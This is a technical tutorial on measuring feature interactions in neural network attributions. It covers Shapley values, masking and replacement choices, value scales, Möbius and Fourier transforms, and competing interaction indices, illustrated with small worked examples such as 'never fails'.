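# Finding which feature interactions drive a neural network's output: group testing, sparse decoding and validation

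## Why single-feature scores miss interactions

Attribution is the part of interpretability research that traces a model's output back to the words of a prompt, patches of an image, parts of the network, or training examples that produced it. It usually gives each of these items one number. Those numbers can fully describe a model that only adds up its evidence, but in a neural network the effect of one item can depend on others. For example, the word "never" lowers the score of many film reviews and raises the score of some others, depending on what follows it.

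An interaction is an effect of a set of features that is not the sum of the effects of its parts. Finding the interactions that matter is a search problem because there are far too many combinations of features to test them all. Researchers have borrowed methods for this search from pooled blood testing, error-correcting codes and ordinary regression.

### Masks, queries and the value function

The review "Her acting never fails to impress" is a standard example. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave it to a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The full review scored +0.98, about as positive as possible. Deleting "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

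Each word here is a feature, meaning any item the experimenter can keep or remove, and n is the number of features. A mask is one choice of which features to keep, and S is the set kept. In the second run, S contains every word except "never". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead defines S as the set of words replaced, so its definition has to be reversed before comparing. A query is one run of the model under one mask, and the value function f(S) is the single number the experimenter records from that run. For a classifier, this number is often a logit, the raw score of a class before conversion into a probability. For a model that writes text, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's original answer has become under the mask.

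Six words allow 2^6 = 64 masks. Two words are enough for the arithmetic, so take "never" and "fails" alone, with invented values:

| Words kept | f |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 |
| both | +1 |

Either word alone makes the review more negative, but the two together make it more positive. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, which treats each word as strongly negative on its own and the combination as strongly positive.

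### One score per word

One way to score "never" is to keep it alone and record the output, which is −1. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) calls this the naive way and shows the problem with the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks", where "heartwarming" by itself would count as praise. Another way is to delete "never" from the full text and record the drop in output, f(both) − f(fails) = 1 − (−1) = +2. The score therefore depends on which other words are present during the test.

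The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the sets of other features that may already be present. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes players arriving in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player gets credit for the change in the group's worth on arriving, and the player's value is the expected credit. With features in place of players, and P for the set of features that came before feature i, the score of i is the average of f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P) over all orders.

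Two words have two orders.

- "Never" first, then "fails": "never" moves f from 0 to −1, a credit of −1. "Fails" moves it from −1 to +1, a credit of +2.
- "Fails" first, then "never": "fails" gets −1 and "never" gets +2.

Each word's Shapley value is (−1 + 2)/2 = +0.5. The two values add up to f(both) − f(neither) = 1, as Shapley values always do. But each word alone is negative, and anyone who saw only the scores would think "never" and "fails" were both mildly positive. Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that single-feature methods make this mistake on the full review, attributing positive sentiment to both words.

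The Shapley value accounts for interactions but does not report them separately. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend it as the remedy for tests that remove one item at a time, because it evaluates each feature in every possible combination with the others. Suppose two words each have an effect of −1 alone but a combined effect of +1. Adding their separate effects predicts −2, so the interaction contributes a surplus of 3. The Shapley value splits this surplus equally between the words, giving each a score of −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. The interaction cannot be recovered from these scores alone. A reader may then conclude that the model weighs each feature independently, a risk that *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) associates with additive explanations in general.

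Two methods made this kind of explanation common. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random subsets of the words and queries the model on what remains. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of words to the answers, giving more weight to masks close to the full text. SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who observed that LIME and several other methods all share one form: a base value plus one number for each feature present. They proved that within this form only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together:

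- the base and the scores add up to the model's output;
- an absent feature gets no credit;
- a feature's score never drops when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every company.

This is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to other single-feature scores, but it has no bearing on whether single-feature scores can describe the model.

The formula can't fit the two-word table. Let c be the base and a and b the two scores. The formula predicts c when neither word is present, c + a and c + b when one is, and c + a + b when both are. The predictions for "neither" and "both" therefore add up to 2c + a + b, and so do the predictions for the two single words. In the table, the first total is +1 and the second is −2. No choice of a, b and c can remove this gap of 3; changing them only moves the error from one row to another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged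 at the outset that when a model is highly non-linear even near the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) examines how bad this gets for larger sets of features. It uses simple functions made of products, such as one that adds 1 for each of two overlapping groups whose features are all present. For each function, the paper computes the smallest total error that any list of per-feature scores could achieve. This minimum grew roughly exponentially with the number of features, n. Some of that growth occurs because the total runs over all 2^n subsets, but the minimum is still well above zero. It falls to zero when groups of features can have their own scores, and a function with m product terms needs at most m groups.

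### Synergy and redundancy

The combined effect of several features can differ from the sum of their separate effects in two ways. In synergy, the combined effect is larger than the sum. In an example from Shapley, one trader owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for $1, but a single glove is worthless. In redundancy, the combined effect is smaller than the sum. If two sentences in a prompt both state the date a question asks for, either one is enough to answer it, and the second adds nothing to the first.

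| Pair | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Surplus over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never", "fails" | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5, +0.5 | +3 |
| left glove, right glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.5, +0.5 | +1 |
| two unrelated reasons | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5, +0.5 | 0 |
| two copies of one fact | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5, +0.5 | −1 |

All four pairs get the same Shapley values, so individual Shapley values cannot show which row applies, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also points out. Someone who wanted to shorten the prompt would need to know this, because deleting one copy of a fact leaves the output unchanged, while deleting one glove removes the pair's entire effect. Removing one item at a time does worse on the last row, because neither deletion changes the output, so both copies score zero and the fact appears not to matter.

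The sign of the surplus roughly indicates which direction applies. A negative surplus can also mean antagonism, where two features that each help on their own do harm together. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore reserves "redundancy" for features that can substitute for one another. With three or more features, using a single signed number per pair causes further problems, which is one reason several competing interaction scores exist.

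Both patterns occur in real models. When a vision-language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found synergy between the patches showing the dog and those showing the ball, and redundancy among different parts of the dog. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of words in BERT and GPT-2 and found that they were often stronger inside idioms such as "break a leg", whose meaning can't be worked out from the separate words. This effect appeared at every distance between the words in BERT, but mainly at longer distances in GPT-2.

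Single-feature scores can highlight words that seem to explain an error even though replacing them doesn't fix it. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the researchers behind SPEX, a search method built on error-correcting codes. They gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly only about 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the answers. SPEX identified a combination of four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is only one prompt, and replacing four words disturbs a text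 more than replacing one or two, so a fairer test would also have replaced four other words.

### Inputs, components and training examples

The same arithmetic works when the features aren't words. Zhang and colleagues argue that three research communities have been solving one problem under different names, and the removal experiment supports their claim. The features can be parts of the input, as above, internal components of the model, or training examples. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) removes a component by setting its weights or activations to zero. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues do this with the attention heads of a Llama model (the units that carry information between positions in a text), and f(S) is the model's accuracy on history questions with only the heads in S working. When the features are training examples, S is the part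 of the training set that the experimenter keeps, f(S) is the margin by which the resulting model prefers the right answer on one test image, and every query requires training a model again. Redundancy is a practical problem with training examples because the individually most influential ones tend to resemble one another, so picking the top scorers yields many near-duplicates, according to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026).

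### The size of the search

Scoring sets of features can capture what single-feature scores miss, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of features. A prompt with 100 features contains 75,287,520 sets of five, and trying each once at ten queries a second would take 87 days for that prompt alone. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. The number of possible masks for n features is 2^n, which is a 31-digit number for 100 features.

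Recovering an arbitrary function f exactly requires all 2^n of its values, because knowing all but one would reveal nothing about the last. Every practical method therefore assumes that f has structure. The main assumption is sparsity, meaning that a small number of features and interactions account for nearly all of f. The task is then to find these few large terms without checking every candidate. The recovered terms make up a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output under any mask.

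The usual measure of how well the surrogate predicts is faithfulness, or R², which is the share of the variation in f across masks that the surrogate captures. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that guess. On the two-word table, the best possible formula with one score per word reaches an R² of 0.18. The Shapley values, used as a formula with a base of 0, predict +0.5 for each single word where the truth is −1, and their R² is −0.64. This comparison is a little unfair because SHAP scores are meant to divide up one output, not to predict the others. But negative values also occur on real inputs, and Butler and colleagues cite them as a reason to use a fitted linear model instead of SHAP as their single-feature baseline. A formula that scores each word −1 and adds +3 when both are present has an R²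 of exactly 1 on the table.

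## Choosing what to remove and what to measure

Before searching, an experimenter has to choose what counts as one feature, what replaces a removed feature, and which number to record as f. Each choice can create or hide interactions even if the model stays the same.

### The size of a feature

A feature in a text can be a word, a sentence or a whole document, and in an image it is usually a square patch. Kang and colleagues used words for film reviews, sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and a 6 × 8 grid of patches for the photograph of the dog. In a task with captioned images, Butler and colleagues used both 48 patches and the words of the caption as features.

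Removing whole sentences instead of single words takes fewer queries. Butler and colleagues set the number of masks at α·n·log₂(n), where n is the number of units and α is between 2 and 8. This rule of thumb was inspired by compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements). For a 400-word passage with 25 sentences, α = 8 gives about 27,700 queries for words and 930 for sentences. Using sentences also reduces the number of possible pairs from 79,800 to 300.

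However, interactions inside a unit can't be detected. If "never fails" is a single feature, only the first and last rows of the two-word table remain, and the phrase gets a score of +1 with no interaction. That score is correct, but it doesn't show that each word is negative by itself.

Removing sentences is safer when each one states a separate fact. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the question is on which day a magazine comes out, and the magazine is identified only as the one that nominated a certain actor for an award. Human annotators marked three sentences from two articles as necessary to answer it. SPEX ranked the interaction among those three sentences first among the three-sentence interactions in the 128-sentence text.

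A compromise is to start with paragraphs and split only the important ones, as some earlier methods cited by Kang and colleagues do. But if the first pass deletes one paragraph at a time, redundant paragraphs, such as two that state the same fact, would seem unimportant and wouldn't be split.

Some text should probably never be removed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, always kept the question in a question-answering input, because without it the model has no indication of what to do with the document. Comparing different kinds of units also requires care, because a pair of phrases contains more text than a pair of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore equalises the number of masked tokens (the words or word pieces that a model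 reads) before comparing explanations.

### What takes the place of a removed feature

Most networks can't accept a hole in their input, so removal usually means replacement. There are several ways to remove "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress":

- A placeholder such as [MASK], or [UNK] for "unknown word", can stand in its place. Kang and colleagues used [UNK] in their text experiments.
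- Deletion gives "Her acting fails to impress", which closes the gap and shifts the later words forward.
- An attention mask leaves the word in the sequence but stops the rest of the network from drawing on it.
- A language model can propose substitutes such as "often" or "rarely", and the experimenter averages the output over them, weighted by their probability.

For images, the usual replacements are black, an average colour or a blur. Kang and colleagues blurred the patches of the dog photograph.

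One objection to masking is that a text full of [MASK] tokens, or a photograph full of black squares, is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output, and any interaction computed from it, may therefore be due to the mask itself.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out parts of an image can badly distort a classifier's output. When patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across many images, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original content by the time a quarter of the image was black. An image starts to look like a crossword only when several patches are black together, so a search could easily report those patches as an interaction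 whatever they originally contained.

The replacement colour also mattered. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight colours, and for ResNet-50 the top-ranked patches agreed between colours hardly more than randomly selected patches would. A vision transformer did much better because it reads an image as a set of separate patches, which the experimenters could drop entirely. It mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

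The evidence for text is milder. Hase and colleagues removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from two standard classification datasets and measured how much accuracy BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, lost under five replacement schemes. [MASK] tokens and attention masks did best. Replacing a word's internal vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did, and deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. Averaging over plausible substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best scheme. However, accuracy is an imperfect test of whether an input resembles the training data, because a fluent substitute can add false evidence that lowers accuracy even when the model is working properly.

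*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) goes further and asserts that [MASK] removes a word's meaning without introducing unfamiliar input. This claim is most plausible for BERT, whose original training consisted largely of filling in [MASK] tokens. Models trained only to continue text, such as Llama, were not trained this way, so the results for BERT are weak evidence about them.

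### How a replacement distorts interactions

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The model is f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), and the input is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4. Replacing x₁ with 2 or x₂ with 3 makes the term zero. A careless experimenter might instead replace both with 1, which does not.

| Features kept | f with replacements 2 and 3 | f with replacements 1 and 1 |
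|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2w |
| x₁ only | 0 | −2w |
| x₂ only | 0 | −w |
| both | w | w |

The middle column has one effect, an interaction of size w. In the right-hand column, f starts at 2w, x₁ alone changes it by −4w, and x₂ alone changes it by −3w. These sum to −5w, so the interaction has to be 6w to reach the true value of w. The right-hand column therefore has four terms instead of one, and its interaction is six times the correct size. Ren and colleagues prove that the number of terms can double with each wrong replacement value. When an interaction involves more features, the extra terms include interactions among fewer of them that the model doesn't have. For instance, if blurring a bird's forehead leaves it half visible, part of the joint effect of forehead, eyes and beak shows up as an interaction between eyes and beak.

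They also measured the problem on 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Their ratio compares the total strength of interactions in partly masked images with that in the originals, after subtracting what pure noise produces. A lower ratio is better.

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| zero (black) | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
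| blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| plausible substitutes | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

No ordinary replacement performs best on both datasets, and the mean value is the best of the four on one and the worst on the other. The learned values come from a procedure that searches for replacements producing as few small interactions as possible, so their low ratios are partly a result of how they were chosen. The procedure recovered about 98% of the correct values in artificial functions for which those values were known. But it relies on the assumption that the simplest account of a model is the true one, and a researcher who chooses replacements this way can't cite the small number of interactions as a discovery about the model.

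Plausible substitutes can create a different problem by making correlated features look redundant in a model that only adds them. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) works out this effect exactly. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. If only one feature is present, the average plausible value of the other is 0.8, so f = 1.8. With both present f = 2, and with neither f = 0. The surplus is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −1.6, which looks like strong redundancy. With a fixed replacement of 0, the surplus is 0.

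Whether −1.6 is a mistake depends on the question. The two measurements carry overlapping information, but the overlap is in the data, and the model performs no computation that combines them. The same thing happens with text. If you delete "York" from "New York", a good language model will put it back. A fixed replacement is better for finding out what a network computes, if you can find one that the network treats as neutral.

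### Remedies and replies

Hase and colleagues worry that explanations made by replacing features may depend on accidents such as the random starting weights, because training did not determine how the model should treat the resulting inputs. In their example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains a prediction by masking the word. This always compares the prediction with the model's output for a lone [MASK], which no training example influenced. They reject the usual form of the objection, which is that nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence comes from lost information or from the strangeness of the input. For one trained model, they argue, the output changed because the experimenter replaced the features.

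Their remedy is to train on masked inputs. Each batch contains every example twice, once intact and once with most of its words removed, under the same label. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacement schemes, while accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. A random search for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence found reductions up to 24 points smaller in the retrained models, which suggests that the masks had caused a good part of the original reduction. However, retraining produces a different model, and someone who wants to explain a deployed model may not be able to retrain it.

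In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct a model's outputs without changing the model. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on masked inputs. The measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when these frequencies match. It is 0.37 if the model predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on intact scans but 10% and 90% of the time on masked ones. Models retrained on masked inputs still had a bias of 0.15 to 0.17 on two sets of medical exam questions, compared with less than 0.03 on three sets of medical images.

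The correction is a linear formula applied to the logits, fitted so that the prediction on a masked input matches the prediction on the intact one. Sridhar and colleagues found that it often beat retraining. It is less helpful for interactions, because a formula that is the same for every mask only rescales and mixes the interactions already in the logits, so false interactions will usually remain. The researchers got better results with a separate formula for each masking rate, but a correction that depends on how many features are missing can itself add interactions.

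A third approach is to write better replacements. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text while keeping every other word unchanged. On three datasets, the resulting word scores matched human annotations 34% to 135% better than LIME's did, measured by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is perfect. The largest gain took the score to only 0.598, which implies that LIME had scored about 0.25, far below chance. Agreement with people also doesn't show that an explanation describes the model correctly. And half of the replacements are meant to push the text towards a different label, so a word's score partly reflects what the language model wrote in its place. The method uses 20 samples per text and scores only single words; an interaction search would need thousands of these rewrites.

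Even with these remedies, what replaces a removed feature still affects the results. A practical precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second replacement and distrust any interaction that disappears.

### The number to record

Suppose the replacement is perfect. The scale of f can still create interactions. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer. Take two features that each add exactly 2 to the log-odds, whatever else is present, and vary only the starting point:

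| Log-odds with neither, one, both | Probability with neither, one, both | Surplus in log-odds | Surplus in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, +2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, +2, +4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 |

Two features whose effects add in log-odds can look synergistic, independent or redundant in probability, depending on the model's initial confidence. Probabilities can't pass 1, so once the probability is high, further evidence can raise it only slightly. Features that add in probability likewise interact in log-odds. No scale avoids this problem, but log-odds are the better default for a classifier because the network computes logits by addition in its last layer and only then converts them to probabilities.

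For film reviews, Kang and colleagues recorded the logit of one class, which has a smaller defect. An interaction in that logit may have no effect on the answer, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Using the difference between two classes' logits avoids this. For the trolley problem, Kang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to answer in one word and recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

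Longer answers need a different measure, usually the log-perplexity of the original answer. To compute it, the experimenter feeds the model the masked prompt followed by the answer it gave to the full prompt, then averages the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The logarithm matters because effects that add in log-perplexity multiply in perplexity, and so produce interactions there. Butler and colleagues describe their method in terms of perplexity, but their experimental details specify the logarithm.

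This works well for an answer of a few words, and both SPEX papers instructed the model to keep its answers as short as possible. In a long answer, averaging over tokens can hide a large change in the one that matters. If a mask cuts the probability of one decisive token from 0.9 to 0.01 in a 300-token answer, log-perplexity rises by only 0.015. Answers with written-out reasoning have another problem. The original reasoning stays in place while the model scores the conclusion, so the conclusion can remain likely even under a mask that would have prevented the model from reaching it. Generating new reasoning under each mask and scoring only the final answer would avoid this, but the reasoning varies from run to run, so each mask would need several runs.

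### When log-probabilities are unavailable

Kang and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, but Sridhar and colleagues point out that some commercial models don't return them. Anyone planning an experiment should check the documentation for the exact model version to see which kind of access it offers. Log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates are enough for a "True" or "False" question. Log-perplexity requires the model to score text that the experimenter supplies, which is a separate function.

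Without either, the experimenter can repeat each query and count the answers, but 100 repetitions would turn the 930 queries for 25 sentences into 93,000. With that many repetitions, the measured frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of 0.05, and a surplus computed from four such frequencies has a standard error of 0.10. Rare answers cause trouble on the log-odds scale because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. At GPT-4o mini's 8% success rate on the trolley problem, about a fifth of 20-run batches would contain no correct answer.

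Free text has no fixed list of answers to count. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) instead measures the distance between the distributions of answers before and after a small change to one token. Kang and colleagues mention similarity between text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) as another option. But a distance doesn't show the direction of a change. If removing one word makes the answers more cautious and removing another makes them bolder, both distances are positive, yet removing both words may return the answers to where they started. A search would then report an interaction even if the two effects simply cancelled.

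The remaining option is to explain a different model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) query a cheaper model in place of an expensive one, after a statistical test that the two behave alike near the input being explained. They report explanations with over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. They did this to save money, but a stand-in with public weights would also supply every logit. However, two models can agree on nearly all answers while combining the evidence differently. Important interactions found in the stand-in therefore need confirming on the original model, where a few dozen repeated queries are affordable.

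## Choosing a definition of interaction

Several definitions turn the recorded outputs into scores for sets of features. On the two-word table, most give "never" and "fails" an interaction of +3. With three or more features, they can disagree even about the sign of an interaction.

In the formulas below, S is still the set of features kept, and T is the set of features to score. Lower-case letters denote numbers of features, so t is the number of features in T.

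### The Möbius transform

The Möbius transform writes f as a sum of effects, each of which appears only when all the features of some set are present:

f(S) = the sum of M(T) over every set T contained in S.

M(T) is the Möbius coefficient of T, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend. The forward transform computes it from the outputs:

M(T) = the sum of (−1)^(t−s) f(S) over every set S contained in T.

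For the two words, M is 0 for the empty set and −1 for each word. For the pair, M is f(both) − f(never) − f(fails) + f(neither) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +3, which is the surplus found earlier.

Single-feature scores can be computed directly from the Möbius coefficients. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among its features, as it split the surplus of 3. Kang and colleagues also give the formula for the Banzhaf value, another single-feature score from game theory, which assigns each feature M(T)/2^(t−1) instead. Both values give each word in a pair half of the pair's coefficient, but each word in a trio gets a third of the trio's coefficient under Shapley and a quarter under Banzhaf.

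The Möbius coefficient of a feature set T depends only on masks that keep nothing outside T. In a 100-word text, the coefficient of a pair of words therefore depends on four masks, each of which removes at least 98 words. These inputs resemble ordinary text the least, so distortions from whatever replaces the removed words matter most for them.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform uses every mask for every coefficient. It writes f as a sum of parity functions, which equal +1 when the mask keeps an even number of T's features and −1 when it keeps an odd number:

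f(S) = the sum of (−1)^|S∩T| F(T) over all sets T,

F(T) = the average of (−1)^|S∩T| f(S) over all 2^n masks S,

where |S∩T| is the number of T's features that the mask keeps.

| Words kept | f | Parity for "never" | Parity for "fails" | Parity for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| both | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

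Each coefficient is the average of the product of f and the matching parity column. The coefficient for "never" is (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25, and the coefficient for "fails" is also −0.25. The coefficient for the pair is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +0.75. The coefficient for the empty set is the plain average of f, which is −0.25.

For a single word, a negative F means that keeping the word raises the output on average, because the parity function is −1 when the word is present. For example, F is −0.25 for "never", and keeping "never" raises the output by 0.5 on average. Software that codes removed features as 1 and kept features as 0 reverses the sign of F for every set with an odd number of features. The formulas here match the equations in *SPEX*, which use S for the words kept, although the paper's text defines S differently.

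### Five interaction indices

An interaction index gives scores to sets of features, usually up to some maximum order. The common ingredient is the discrete derivative, which measures the interaction of T while a set P of other features stays in place. For features i and j it is

f(P with both) − f(P with i) − f(P with j) + f(P).

When P is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient. The indices differ in how they weigh the other choices of P.

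Suppose a question has three clues, A, B and C. Each adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further 6, so the output is 0, 1, 2 or 9 depending on how many clues are present. The interaction of A and B is 0 without C and 6 with C, so their score depends on how often C is present.

- The Banzhaf interaction index tosses a fair coin for every other feature. C is present half the time, so the pair gets 3.
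- The Shapley interaction index ties A and B together, puts the features in random order, and measures the interaction with whatever came before the pair. C comes first in half the orders, which again gives 3. With more features the two indices diverge, because random orders produce very small and very large sets P more often than coin tosses do.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, introduced, leaves A and B separate and counts only the features that precede both. C does so in a third of the orders, so the pair gets 2. This applies only to sets of the maximum order. Smaller sets get their Möbius coefficients.
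- Faith-Shap fits a formula. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the scores up to the maximum order that best predict f across masks, with a weighted squared error. The formula has to match the output exactly when all features are present and when none are.
- Faith-Banzhaf fits the same kind of formula but weights all masks equally and requires no exact match.

The table gives the scores for a maximum order of two. The last column shows how well the scores, used as a formula, predict all eight outputs.

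| Index | Each clue | Each pair | Sum of scores | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.5 | 3 | 16.5 | −2.08 |
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 3 | 18 | −3.32 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.5 | 3 | 8.25, including a base of 0.75 | 0.92 |

The first two indices do badly in the last column because their scores were not designed to be added together. Faith-Banzhaf has the highest R² possible for a formula limited to pairs, but it gives each clue a score of −0.5, although no clue ever lowers the output. In a best-fit formula, a single feature's score partly compensates for errors in the pair terms, so reading it as that feature's effect is risky. This score also changes with the maximum order. If the formula has no pairs, Faith-Banzhaf gives each clue 2.5.

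### The dispute over axioms

For single features, the Shapley value is the only scoring method that satisfies four conditions. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores, and the dummy condition means that a feature that has no influence gets a score of zero. Efficiency, which is SHAP's first condition, means that the base and the scores add up to the output.

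The same four conditions, extended to sets, allow many different indices. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) describes the right extension of the Shapley value as an open question. Linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition force an index to be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of T and P, but researchers disagree about what to add to these three conditions.

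The game theorists Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which sets the interaction of A and B equal to A's score when B is always present minus A's score when B is absent. This is close to what most people mean by an interaction, and it leads to the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. However, these indices don't satisfy efficiency, which requires all the scores to add up to the total being explained. The Shapley values of the three clues already add up to that total, 9, and the pairs add another 9.

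Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the excess has no fixed size. For a product of n features that is worth 1 when all are present, the Shapley interaction scores of the pairs add up to n/2. For a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present, every pair gets a Shapley interaction of 0 and the trio gets −2. They find this unreasonable for a function that consists entirely of interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

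The zero is a correct average, though. Without the third voter, two voters need each other, and their interaction is +1. With the third voter, either one is enough, and their interaction is −1. The Shapley-Taylor score of 1/3 doesn't show this reversal either, since it follows from symmetry and the requirement that the three pairs' scores sum to 1. The Möbius coefficients show it, with +1 for each pair and −2 for the trio.

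To get a unique index, Shapley-Taylor, Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency and an "interaction distribution" axiom, which keeps large interactions out of the scores of smaller sets below the maximum order. Tsai and colleagues object that the resulting single-feature scores depend only on what each feature does alone. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two people. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, so the pair score is positive even though the friction reduces output. Their own index, Faith-Shap, gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. If the friction is 0.2, the full group's output is 0 and so are all the Shapley-Taylor scores, although every group of two to ten people produces something.

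The only irregularity in this example is in groups of one person, which Shapley-Taylor uses to calculate its single scores. This is worrying for neural networks because we have the least reason to trust them to behave regularly on nearly empty inputs.

Faith-Shap also has a weakness, which comes from how it weights masks. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five, and the formula must match the network exactly on the masks that keep all or none of the features. Kang and colleagues compared the indices on random masks. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, formulas with pairs reached an R² of 0.93 with Faith-Shap and 0.96 with Faith-Banzhaf. For questions about passages of 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Shap fell to −19.14, while Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.63. The test favours Faith-Banzhaf, which minimises error on random masks, but a score of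 −19.14 still means that the Faith-Shap formula is useless for predicting the output when about half the sentences are missing.

Each index is the only one that satisfies its own axioms, so we can't use the uniqueness proofs to choose between sets of axioms. Whether the scores should add up to the network's output depends on whether the reader wants to divide that output among the interactions or predict other outputs.

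### Converting Fourier coefficients into other scores

An experimenter who has the Fourier coefficients doesn't need to choose an index in advance, because all the other indices can be computed from them. In this table, U runs over every set that contains T, including T itself, and u is the size of U. The last two columns show the results of each formula for the two-word example.

| Score of T | Formula | "never" | Pair |
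|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | (−2)^t F(T) | +0.5 | +3 |
| Möbius | (−2)^t × sum of F(U) | −1 | +3 |
| Shapley interaction | (−2)^t × sum of F(U)/(u − t + 1), using only U with u − t even | +0.5 | +3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, maximum order ℓ | (−2)^t × sum of F(U), using only U with u ≤ ℓ | −1 (ℓ = 2) | +3 (ℓ = 2) |

The Banzhaf interaction is a rescaled Fourier coefficient. Butler and colleagues give it as −2F(T) in the conversion table of their ProxySPEX preprint, but that is correct only for single features. For the pair "never" and "fails", it would give −1.5 instead of +3, mislabeling a synergy as a redundancy. Kang and colleagues derive the correct formula in the appendix to *SPEX*.

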